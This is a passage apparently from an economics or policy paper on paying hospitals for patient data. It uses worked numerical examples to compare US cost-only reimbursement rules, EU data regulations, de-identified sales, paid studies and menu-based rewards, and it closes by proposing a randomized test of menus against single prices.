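Even with a perfect audit, the hospital can recover only the costs that the law allows. The American rule and the European Health Data Space regulation list preparation and related expenses, but not the expected losses from a leak, from patients who leave or from helping a competitor. Suppose these losses add 2 to the hospital's cost for either file. A hospital that is paid only its preparation costs then loses 2 by sharing. In the United States, it can refuse, and the collector earns nothing. Without the legal limit on payment, the collector could raise both rewards by 2 and still earn 21.

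A hospital that values the research at 2 or more would still share. Under the limit, hospitals with a stake in the results, such as university hospitals, are therefore more likely to share, and the patients in the collector's data may be less typical. In Europe, the hospital will have to bear the loss.

Reimbursement also gives a hospital less reason to become more efficient. Suppose a hospital with old software could spend 10 on new software and cut the cost of a full file from 44 to 20. With a fixed reward of 44, it would gain 14 after paying for the software. With a cost-only fee, the collector would get the whole saving. The collector could offer to buy the software, but under the American rule anything the hospital keeps for its other work probably counts as extra payment, as the computers do.

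An access body could instead pay every hospital 32 for a full file, the average of the two costs. Hospitals with modern software would gain 12 each, those with old software would lose 12, and any hospital that modernised would keep what it saved. Sharing would have to be compulsory, because hospitals with old software would otherwise refuse. But the regulation provides for compensation of "costs incurred", so paying 32 to a hospital that spent 20 might not be lawful. A fixed payment also rewards a hospital for preparing its records carelessly.

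### Lawful ways to pay more than cost

An American collector can avoid the legal limit on price by buying de-identified records. Suppose removing identifiers lowers the full file's value from 60 to 55 and leaves the basic file's value at 30. If the hospital's other losses are still 2, the collector can offer 30 for the full file and 18 for the basic one, and earn 18.5 on average. That is only 2.5 less than it would earn from identifiable records without a legal limit, and far more than it would earn if the hospital refused a cost-only fee. The rule therefore gives collectors a reason to accept less detailed records so that they can choose what to pay. Patients gain some privacy but lose the right to refuse the sale, which they would have had if the hospital sold identifiable records at a profit.

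A collector can also pay the hospital to run a study. According to the Federal Register notice, this is not a sale even if the sponsor receives identifiable results, because the data are a by-product of the service. It is a sale if the payment is mainly for records the hospital already holds. A collector could offer a menu of studies with different amounts of testing and analysis, and the hospital could earn a rent on the work. This arrangement suits new research better than the purchase of an old archive.

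The American rule sets no cost limit for public health data. The department left the limit out after organisations warned that it could discourage voluntary reporting. Others made a similar argument about research, but the statute required the limit there.

### Terms a collector cannot impose

Article 13 of the Data Act restricts take-it-or-leave-it offers between enterprises, and unlike Article 9 it covers voluntary as well as compulsory sharing. An unfair term is not binding if one side imposed it and the other tried and failed to negotiate it. The article does not apply to the price or the main subject of the contract, so a collector can still offer a menu of files and rewards.

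The terms around the menu need more care, because a clause is unfair if it gives the collector the exclusive right to decide whether the data conform to the contract. A collector that wants to void payment after a failed quality test should therefore let a neutral party run the test or let the hospital challenge the result.

The act also presumes a clause unfair if it lets the collector substantially change the agreed price, unless the contract states a valid reason and gives the hospital a right to leave. This protects a hospital from some price cuts during a long contract, but the collector can still offer less in a new contract next year, so the ratchet effect remains.

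### What organisations receive in practice

One form of actual payment is a flat price, like the one the Shandong hospital received, which gives little information about costs. If the hospital decided sensibly, its total cost was no more than the price, but the next buyer cannot tell whether the hospital would have accepted half as much.

Eli Lilly's TuneLab and the credit bureau PayNet reward organisations with access to models or data instead of money. The British lenders' rule of equal exchange is closer to a menu, because a lender that finds sharing burdensome can presumably choose to contribute and receive a lower level of data. A collector designing a menu would adjust the rate of exchange to limit rents.

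In the study of PayNet, lenders joined sooner when they had less to lose or more to gain, which is some evidence that rewards lead organisations to share. But nobody randomly assigned lenders different terms, and the bureau's growth changed both the benefit of joining and the harm of staying out. The study therefore cannot show how many more lenders would have joined for a given payment, or whether a menu would have worked better than a single offer.

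A direct test would randomly assign hospitals to receive either a single price or a menu. In the laboratory example, a single price of 20 for a full file should attract only the modern half, while the unrestricted menu should attract everyone, with the other half supplying basic files. Real differences would probably be smaller. If the menu raised participation from 50% to 70%, a test would need about 90 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. A national network might have enough hospitals to run this test, but a company buying from three hospitals would not.
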